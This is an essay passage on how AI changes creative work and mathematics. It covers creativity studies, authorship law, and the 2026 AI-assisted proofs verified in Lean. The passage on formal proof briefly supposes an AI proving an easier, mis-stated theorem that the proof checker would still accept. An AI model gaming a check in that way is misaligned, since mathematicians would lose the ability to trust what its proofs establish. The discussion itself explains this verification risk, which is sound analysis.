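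Looking things up doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, a tendency they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain step by step how the devices worked. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argued in 2024 that AI tools could similarly lead scientists to believe they understand more about the world than they do.

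People who think they have grasped an AI's idea can check by trying to explain it without help, as in Rozenblit and Keil's method, or by using it on a new problem, as the grandmasters did. But somebody has to know whether the new answer is right, and in the grandmaster study AlphaZero supplied the correct moves. That was reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero had shown its strength by winning games. In a field such as pensions policy, where results take decades, a person could pass the AI's test just by learning to agree with it.

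## Creative work and the value of human authorship

A short story may never clearly succeed or fail the way a pension scheme eventually does, because two careful readers can disagree about it without either being mistaken. Researchers who study creative work therefore usually measure how highly judges rate each work and how much the works in a group differ from one another. AI often raises the ratings and makes the works more alike.

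### Better stories that resemble each other

The best-known evidence of this trade-off is an experiment with very short stories. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) compared stories by people who wrote alone with stories by people who could first ask a language model for ideas. The 600 evaluators found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and less creative writers gained the most. Each writer therefore had a good reason to use the AI's ideas, but the stories that used them were more alike.

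*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found that people with AI did somewhat better on creative tasks than people alone (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). AI alone did about as well as people alone. Newer models working alone produced better ideas than older ones, but people gained consistently from working with GPT-3.5 and not significantly from working with GPT-4. These comparisons are between different studies, so differences in the tasks may explain part of the result.

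*AutoAnalysis* also found that people and generative AI were more evenly matched on creation tasks than on decisions, which may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that human-AI pairs did better on creation tasks. If so, that advantage should shrink as AI gets better at creative work.

### Adding a person to the AI's work

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, had people and AI write stories in relay. A different contributor handled each stage, from planning and writing through two rounds of reviewing and revising. Raters who didn't know who wrote each story gave the all-AI stories an average of 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. The human stories were more varied, scoring 0.53 for diversity against 0.19 for the AI stories, on a measure where 0 would mean that all the stories for a prompt were the same. For one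 prompt, two separate AI relays each wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

The researchers then gave people a single role in an AI relay. None of the roles made the final stories clearly more or less creative than the all-AI ones. Diversity rose to 0.36 when a person planned the story, 0.28 when a person wrote the first draft and 0.40 when a person revised. It stayed at 0.21 when people only reviewed. People might expect to keep reviewing once AI does the writing, but these reviewers could only comment, and the AI revisers mostly ignored their comments. Participants also enjoyed reviewing less than writing.

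Whether the human planner helped depends on what the stories are for. For someone who wants one good story, the planner had no measurable benefit. A magazine editor who needs 20 stories might pay for the planner, because 20 similar stories would make a dull magazine. We could call this synergy only after deciding how much variety is worth, which the ratings don't measure. The results may not apply to a novelist using a current system, because the AI was GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, and the writers were people recruited online.

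Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*. They asked people for very short stories and for hypotheses about odd events, such as stars disappearing one by one from the sky. Unaided people suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. Three of the AI's answers involved a sheet or wave of dark matter drifting across the galaxy. When everyone used the same model in a simple way, average quality rose most if people copied its answer unchanged. Editing the AI's draft, or giving it a draft to finish, preserved more variety but improved quality less, so on quality these arrangements produced augmentation without synergy.

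*AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI can be a useful critic of another AI's ideas, a role people might hope to keep. One copy of GPT-4 proposed a solution to a problem, such as how society could save water, and a second copy scored it out of 10 and suggested improvements. They repeated this until the score reached 10, which took about four exchanges. Trained human judges found the results more creative than those of human pairs on all three problems. The study can't show that a good human critic would add nothing, because it had no mixed pairs of a person and an AI, and the human pairs weren't professionals.

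### Where variety comes from

The effect of AI on variety depends on how many people use it. Suppose a share x of writers use the same AI and the rest write alone. If we pick two works at random, the chance that both writers worked alone is (1 − x)², the chance that both used the AI is x², and the chance of one of each is 2x(1 − x). Nguyen and colleagues therefore write the average difference between two works as

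D(x) = (1 − x)²D₁ + x²D₂ + 2x(1 − x)D₃,

where D₁ is the average difference between two unaided works, D₂ the difference between two AI-assisted works, and D₃ the difference between one of each.

With D₁ = 0.6, D₂ = 0.2 and D₃ = 0.7 as illustrative values, variety first rises to about 0.62 when a sixth of writers use the AI, because its idea is new to the group. Variety falls back to 0.6 when a third use it, and to 0.2 when everyone does, because more stories repeat the same idea, such as the dark-matter hypothesis.

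The stage at which people use AI also affects how varied their work is. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. When the AI suggested the metaphors, they became less varied as a group. When people thought of their own metaphors and the AI only helped to explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without AI, though the explanations became more similar in style. AI suggestions also tended to raise individual writers' ratings, so writers who wanted high ratings had a reason to use AI in the way that reduced variety most.

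AI ideas don't always have that effect. In one arrangement that Nguyen and colleagues tested, people could ask the AI for ideas but had to write their own hypotheses, which were more varied than those of people working without AI. Dong and Yakura's participants could accept a finished metaphor from the AI, which may explain the different result.

It's unclear how long people will continue to produce more varied work than AI. Dong and Yakura had AI models imitate their participants, using each person's age, education, first language and other details. The best model's work was only 75.3 per cent as varied as that of the unaided human group. Making the models' word choices more random helped until about one word in seven from one model was gibberish. But Nguyen and colleagues used five models and many invented personalities instead of a single model, and got more variety in most of the setups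 they tried. AI writing may be uniform partly because of how companies train and deploy their models, in which case a superintelligent system could produce far more varied work than people if its developers wanted it to.

### Blind tests against trained writers

Comparisons with online volunteers set a low bar. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes a harder test, in which judges compared AI excerpts with excerpts by writers trained on Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. Some models worked from instructions and examples in a prompt, while others were fine-tuned (trained further) on the books of the author whose style they were to match. The table gives the share of comparisons in which judges preferred the human excerpt, calculated from the study's figures.

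| Comparison | Expert judges | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted AI | 83% | 44% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned AI | 38% | 31% |
| Match to the author's style, prompted AI | 72% | 53% |
| Match to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 19% | 20% |

Experts strongly preferred the human writers' work until the AI had trained on books by the author it was imitating. The study suggests that this training removed the clichés and overly ornate phrases by which experts had recognised AI writing. But the AI needed the author's books to do this, and matching an established style in a short excerpt doesn't show that an AI could keep a novel interesting for 400 pages, or invent a style that later writers would want to imitate.

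Readers disagree about which writing is better. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found only moderate agreement on writing quality among 28 MFA-trained readers (0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect) and much less among 516 general readers (0.08). So even when a majority prefers AI writing, many readers can still prefer the human writing every time.

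### How people respond when they know who made it

People often keep their preference for human work even when they can't tell which work is human. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a test in which 11,123 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten guessed whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. The typical reader got 60 per cent right. AI had produced 26 of the pictures and 55.6 per cent of the readers' favourites. Yet readers were about 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite. Among those who most disliked AI art, 37 per cent chose an AI-made favourite and believed a person had made it. The AI pictures also depended on human choices, however, because people who make AI art had submitted them and the blog's author had removed those with obvious defects.

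Researchers test whether a label changes people's opinions by showing the same work with different labels. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 565 people gave identical paintings lower ratings for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the paintings were labelled as AI-made. Chen and colleagues report that researchers have found similar effects for music.

The penalty can persist when people judge the AI's work to be better. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also describes an older news experiment in which readers who didn't know the source found computer-written articles more credible, but readers rated articles higher when told that a person had written them. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery similarly found that readers rated ChatGPT's poems higher than poems by writers such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, but rated poems lower when told that an AI had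 written them. The comparison group saw the name of a known poet, so the poet's reputation may account for some of the gap.

Readers who rate a poem lower because it is labeled as AI-written may still prefer it to a person's poem. Suppose readers who don't know who wrote the poems give an AI's poem 5.5 out of 7 and a person's poem 5.0. If the AI label lowers its poem's rating by 0.7 points, that poem drops to 4.8, below the person's. But if a better AI wrote a poem worth 6.5, it would still score 5.8 after the same penalty. The experiments establish that there is a penalty, but we can't tell from them how large an advantage in quality it could outweigh, or whether it will shrink as people get used to AI.

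Readers sometimes have good reason to value a text less when they learn that an AI wrote it. *Know Your Author* (2026) suggests that labels may matter because people value effort and assume that an AI's text took seconds. Someone who enjoys a poem and then calls it badly written on learning its source is being inconsistent. But a widow loses something real when she learns that a program wrote a beautiful letter of condolence, because she thought a friend had sat down and found the words. People want work of this kind partly because a human made it, and a superintelligence couldn't supply that by writing better. They can get it only if they can trust what they are told about who made the work, as the blog readers' favourites show.

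### Who counts as the author in law

United States copyright law requires a human author, however good the work is. The leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerns a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register it, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself as the owner, according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied but One Thing Is Cert-ain*. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The denial isn't a ruling on the merits, as Hicks Johnson's *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI’s Authorship Question* notes, so the Court could still take up the question in another case.

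Thaler had disclaimed any creative role, so his case left open how much a person must do to be an author. The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give a person enough control to be the author of the result. A prompt mostly conveys ideas, and the system determines how to express them, often differently each time. People can still be authors of what they contribute, such as a drawing that remains recognisable in the output, their own changes to the output, or a creative arrangement of AI-made parts.

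The US Copyright Office doesn't treat someone as the author of an AI-generated image just because they wrote many prompts. Jason Allen said he had entered at least 624 prompts to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, but the Office refused to register it unless he disclaimed the parts the AI had generated. The Beijing Internet Court reached a different result in a 2023 case, recognising a man as the author of an AI-generated image because of the prompts and settings he had chosen.

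Copyright is an imperfect guide to who did the creative work. In the US, an employer can be the legal author of something an employee made, and the rules are partly meant to encourage investment. But the US Copyright Office distinguishes control over the details of a work from the authority to order or reject it, and that distinction is useful for thinking about partnership.

### When the making matters

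The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that people can lose something valuable even if automation gives them better results. They use AlphaGo as an example but are mainly concerned with work, where they think achievement is an important source of meaning. In their view, the size of an achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how far the person's own abilities produced it, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Automation can make the result more valuable while weakening the person's connection to it. Danaher and Nyholm call this an "achievement gap", in which something good happens but nobody deserves much credit for it. Some mathematicians have described a similar sense of loss.

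New kinds of achievement can make up for those that people lose to technology. Photography reduced the demand for painted portraits, but it also created a new art. This argument is less reassuring about superintelligence, which might do the new activities better than people as soon as they appeared. The argument would then have to rest on achievements that don't depend on being the best, such as running a marathon, which is still an achievement even though a car could cover the distance in half an hour.

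In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world where people no longer need to do anything for practical reasons. Machines do all the jobs, and even private efforts lose their usual point, as exercise would if a pill made people equally fit. Bostrom thinks people could still do things for their own sake, or adopt artificial goals, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that carried it there wouldn't help. Other people can also give someone a reason to act in person. If a bride wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a better singer can't do it for him.

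These are good reasons to keep writing and painting, but they don't support a partnership with AI. If the value comes from doing the work oneself, more help from an AI leaves less of that value.

### A director, a patron and a person with one prompt

Defenders of working with AI can answer that choosing, commissioning and editing are achievements too. For example, a film director may not act, operate the camera or write the music, but she chooses the cast, asks for another take, and cuts a scene that everyone else likes. The film would differ in many ways if someone else had directed it. She has used skill over many months to shape it, so she meets all of Danaher and Nyholm's conditions, even though she shares the credit.

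A patron has a weaker claim to the work itself. Pope Julius II commissioned the Sistine Chapel ceiling. By Michelangelo's account, the original plan was to paint the twelve apostles, but he objected that it would be a poor thing and got permission to paint something far more ambitious. Julius deserves credit as a patron for choosing the artist, paying him and accepting a better plan, but not as the ceiling's painter.

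If a person types "a sad painting of a harbour at dusk" and keeps the first result, the picture may be beautiful, and the person chose to make it, but anyone else who typed those words could have got one just as good. Making it took almost no effort or skill. A quick act can still be a creative contribution. Marcel Duchamp needed little time to sign a urinal and submit it to an exhibition as *Fountain* in 1917, but he contributed an original idea of his own about what could count as art. A single prompt could contain an idea of that kind, though most don't.

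Someone who starts with one prompt can become more like a director by rejecting results, changing the composition and working towards something they have in mind. A much more capable AI may have the opposite effect. It might learn a director's taste so well that it offers the cut she would have chosen after a week of trying alternatives. She can still reject it, and because it is her film, she isn't wrong to prefer a version that most viewers would rate lower. But if she accepts every suggestion because she can no longer think of anything she would rather have, she is doing the work of a patron, even though she still has a director's authority.

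## Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, so their field shows more clearly than the arts what happens to experts when AI systems outpace them. AI systems outpaced many mathematicians in 2026. Between May and November, these systems took a leading part in settling several problems that people had failed to solve for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics.

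### Results from May to August

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Noga Alon described as "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, however n points are arranged on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every δ above zero. The model found arrangements of ever more points that have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero. Although people had failed to find such a construction, nine mathematicians were then able to write an exposition of the argument.

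In July a mathematician at Anthropic said that the company's model Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. The conjecture concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. Anyone with algebra software can confirm such a counterexample, even if it was hard to find.

The August result concerned the zeta function, which takes complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). The function's zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from some that are easy to describe, have a real part of exactly 1/2. On a graph they would all lie on one vertical line, called the critical line.

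An unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found along the way that more than two-thirds of the zeros are on the critical line and are also simple, meaning that each counts only once, unlike the zero of x², which counts twice. Brian Conrey had shown in 1989 that more than two-fifths of the zeros are on the line. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the work to understand it, while another employee worked with Claude on a version that a computer could check. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

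Other mathematicians soon built on the result. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites Lamzouri's new proof from September and Knausgård's slight improvement, to 67.35 per cent, from October. This is good evidence that people understood what Claude had found, unless AI did most of the later work too.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and formal proof

On 4 September Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and many experts already understood his argument, which the AI had to translate into formal language.

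A formal proof spells out every step in a language so strict that a program can check it against the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians. A small part of the Lean software, the kernel, checks the proofs, and a shared library called Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can use. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) shows how quickly this work has changed. People spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, which ran to about 500,000 lines, while the AI proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines.

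Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who had been leading a human project to formalise the same theorem, to look at the code. As he describes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), his own computer ran out of memory, and he refused to make any claim about the proof until he could see it run. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. AI had done nearly all the translating, and Buzzard's part was to check that it had been done.

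The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove it. A slip that made a hard theorem easy would be more dangerous, since an AI could prove the easy version and the kernel would accept it.

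### Navier–Stokes and the October release

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time, which is one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had shown that it can when an outside force acts on the fluid. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about results that he and Alpöge had obtained with AI on related equations, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) recounts. Buckmaster credited the basic approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and stressed that no language model had proposed it.

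In addition to the two groups' disagreement over priority, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

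Both groups relied on Lean. Buckmaster and Alpöge held back a fourth result in September because Lean had not finished verifying it. A few years earlier, mathematicians in their position would probably have relied on their own reading and that of a few colleagues.

In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once. Buzzard counts 722 papers, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, so they may have been counting different things. Three papers have been retracted because of a sign error, too few to explain the difference of 16.

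None of those three had come with Lean code. About 290 of the others had, but in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard had no reason to think that the remaining formal proofs would fail the standard tests, but in mid-November nobody had run all the tests on many of them. Publishing had become faster than even automated checking, because people still had to choose what to check and judge whether it was the right thing.

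### Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On Friday 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying he had proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude. He linked to about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper.

The Riemann hypothesis, if true, limits how far the count of primes below any given number can be from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Computers have already counted the primes that far, but the hypothesis would give a similar guarantee for numbers of any size.

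The work took six weeks, according to the timeline in Alpöge's note, which Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises. He began in earnest on 6 October by adapting existing methods, then turned to the distribution of the primes on 20 October. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when he and Claude combined several methods. A day later they had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

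The starting point was a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method puts a limit on the number of solutions to an equation. Suppose there are N solutions, and someone constructs a polynomial of degree d that has a zero at every solution, each counting m times. A polynomial of degree d can't have more than d zeros in total, so

m × N ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m.

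The limit gets tighter the more times each zero counts. Stepanov showed that a zero counts many times by using a version of differentiation from calculus, but nobody can differentiate whole numbers in that way. Alpöge instead used a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link takes the place of an extra repeated zero. Claude suggested using √X links for primes up to X, or about 1,000 links for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

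By his account, he had the idea of combining two methods and found the right setting for them, and Claude then completed the argument. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a passage reprinted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He also said that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and he has little expertise in some of the theory used in the last stage. In a footnote, he warned that his descriptions of Claude's parts, which he had paraphrased from a machine-written summary, might make no sense. He directed the work in the early weeks, but by the end he was closer to a patron, able to see that the work was complete but not to supervise every step.

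It's hard to say how much Alpöge contributed, because no one gave the same version of Claude the same problem without him. The closest comparison is the August attempt, when Claude fell short, apparently with much less guidance. But Alpöge used an internal version of Claude that may have been stronger, so either his guidance or a better model could explain the difference. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that Steven Strogatz of Cornell University thought it clear that Alpöge had played a central role, and compared him to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), said he didn't know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power.

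Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* reports that Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude and published the proof the day after the company's stock market debut. He called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it would be wrong. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can check the proof without trusting him. But readers have to rely on his account of who did what, and he had a personal reason to stress his own part and a commercial reason to stress Claude's.

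### What checking 17 million lines establishes

The people who develop and maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for confidence. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had carefully vetted. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that he had proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Several proof-checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the whole argument.

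Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The code therefore does not assume the hypothesis, or anything equivalent, in order to prove it. The certified result also includes the generalised hypothesis for the family of Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider families that mathematicians would like it to cover.

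One program checked the exported proof in just over three minutes. A person would need about 20 months to read the original code at one line a second for eight hours a day, without checking any of it.

The proof checkers could be wrong. Lean's kernel had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another that different people wrote in a different language. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is sound.

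People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. For the Riemann hypothesis this was fairly easy. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described their formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before there was any proof to check, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

Other theorems are harder to state. Buzzard reports that a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond what is in Mathlib. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code contained the definitions that the theorem's statement depends on. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated definitions carefully. Checking them is still a small job compared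 with the proof, but it takes expertise, and a person who skips it doesn't know what the machine has proved.

With this exception, mathematics has found a partial answer to the problem of a bridge design that no engineer can follow. The independent checks came from other programs, which are much simpler than the AI and can be inspected by people. The method works because a theorem follows from its axioms alone. Such a program could not confirm that a bridge designed by an AI will stand, because that also depends on the steel, the soil and the wind.

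People also continue to decide when a problem counts as solved. On 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require that a solution appear in a suitable publication, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it.

### Attempts at a readable proof

Most mathematicians had hoped for more than a certified proof that nobody could explain. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. Alpöge had said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 unreadable pages, but three days later he admitted that the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge suspected that most of it was unnecessary, and he soon turned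 out to be right.

| Version | Released | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's Lean proof | 20 November | 17.4 million lines |
| Michael Rubinstein's explanation (second version, incomplete) | 22 November | 265 pages |
| Luke Sernau and colleagues' Lean proof, for readability | 25 November | about 300,000 lines |
| Luke Sernau and colleagues' Lean proof, for compactness | 25 November | about 76,000 lines |
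| Bartosz Naskręcki's explanation | late November | 1,155 pages |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project's explanation | late November | 1,687 pages |
| Olga Holtz's explanation | 2 December | 6 pages |

Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof. This was safe because Lean could confirm after every change that the shorter version still proved the same theorems.

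Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote his explanation with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It presents the core of the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible yet limited in size. These two properties are hard to combine. A whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰, for example, can't be small unless it is zero. Knowing this idea is much closer to understanding than having a computer confirm the proof, because a mathematician could try the idea on another problem.

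The two longest explanations are largely AI-made, and nobody had completed an independent human review of them by the end of November. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Holtz, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, built on Sernau's and Rubinstein's work to set out the main mechanism in six pages. Such a short account presumably leaves much to the reader and to earlier results. A paper can cite known theory in a line, whereas Alpöge and Claude had to formalise anything missing from Mathlib.

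Within two weeks, experts who had checked the result were starting to understand it. This was faster than many people had expected from the first headlines, though most of the experts still could not understand the full argument.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published a rival draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI. The 940-page draft takes a completely different approach. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, thought it was credible and had no major gaps, but Masullo himself said it was not fit for submission. Calegari was more doubtful, and thought Vakil's post had implied an endorsement and set up a false battle between people and machines. No formal version exists, and mathematicians were still working through the draft at the start of December.

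Masullo had avoided AI partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas without crediting him. According to Off the Kuff, he saw the imperfections in his draft as evidence that a person had done all the work. If the proof holds up, one person will have understood every part of it from the beginning, though other people may take much longer to verify it than Lean took to check Alpöge's.

### Answers and understanding

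*On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston, is the classic account of what a proof is for. It discusses the controversy over Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 computer proof that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was right. People wanted to understand why the theorem was true, as well as know that it was. He gave the example of someone who prints out the first 10,000 primes and finds that the list isn't what they wanted, because in his view mathematicians want understanding rather than a collection of answers.

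In March, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Most of them already believed the hypothesis was true, so confirmation taught them little. If the proof contains new ideas that work elsewhere, people will benefit from those ideas only by extracting them or asking an AI to do so.

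Not everyone ranks understanding first. Hales says he cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. Many published theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form. A machine-checked proof of either hypothesis would remove an assumption for people who use the theorems that depend on it, even if no one could explain the proof. A physicist who needs an answer may also care more about whether it is reliable than whether anyone understands the proof.

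*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warns that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. If AI writes millions of lines of a library of formal proofs, the library can be correct and still be hard for people to learn from.

### Whether people will keep a role

In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman and Yu Deng won Fields Medals, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics. They disagree about how AI will change the field. Tsimerman, who announced at the time that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, thinks AI will very soon be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". Deng, of the University of Chicago, expects AI to help mathematicians, not replace them, with people proposing the theories, ideas and frameworks and AI handling the technical details. As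 AI improves, he said, "we'll redefine what are technical details".

Some current work fits Deng's description. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026), on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, reports that its author had the idea, got a first proof from the model GPT-6.1 Sol and then improved that proof. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, similarly chooses a project's aims and methods before asking AI to fill in the proof.

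Calculations that once counted as research became routine when computers could do them, and mathematicians moved on to harder questions. That worked because there was always harder work left for people. Several mathematicians told Understanding AI that AI would not be good at building new theories. Tsimerman was sceptical, because people had said the same first about mathematics in general and then about research. Alpöge's proof doesn't settle the question, since he says the first ideas came from his own guidance, but Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain seems to be more than a technical detail.

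Experts' forecasts have been unreliable. In March 2025 Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto bet that by 2030 AI would still be unable to write papers on its own that matched the best of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet. Not long before Alpöge's announcement, Tao, who knew these systems well, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

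If AI finds the proofs, people might still digest them by finding the main ideas, removing what is unnecessary and explaining the rest. Events in the two weeks after Alpöge's announcement suggest that there is demand for this work, but are less encouraging about whether people will be the ones to do it. Claude helped to shorten the code, and AI wrote much of the longest explanations. Rubinstein and Holtz made the argument easier to approach, but we don't know how long an AI would have needed to write something as good as Holtz's six pages. Since AI has learned to find proofs, there is little reason to expect that explaining them will remain beyond it.

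People have one advantage in explaining mathematics to other people, because a mathematician who has just struggled with a step knows where others are likely to get stuck. But an AI that talks to thousands of students could learn that too, perhaps better than any single teacher. AI may take over writing explanations, as it may any other contribution. Each person still has to follow the explanation for themselves, and a better AI teacher makes that easier.

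This may be enough for people who study mathematics to understand it. Calegari tells his students that understanding is the goal, and he agrees with Tsimerman that anyone who wants to prove theorems for personal glory has chosen the wrong time. He thinks people who want understanding have much to look forward to.

But a field also needs people to enter it. Thurston described how, early in his career, he proved theorems about structures called foliations so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the subject and graduate students heard that he was cleaning it out. He thought that many interesting questions remained, and later put more effort into sharing his ways of thinking so that others could work alongside him. An AI could have the same effect on many subjects at once. It may also solve the manageable problems that graduate students use to learn research. Funding could suffer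 too if the public comes to believe that AI can replace mathematicians. According to Understanding AI, a White House report used AI in mathematics as a case study while arguing for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions. Following the proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes years of training in number theory, and if nobody pays for that training, very few people will be able to understand even a perfect explanation.

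## Software and AI research

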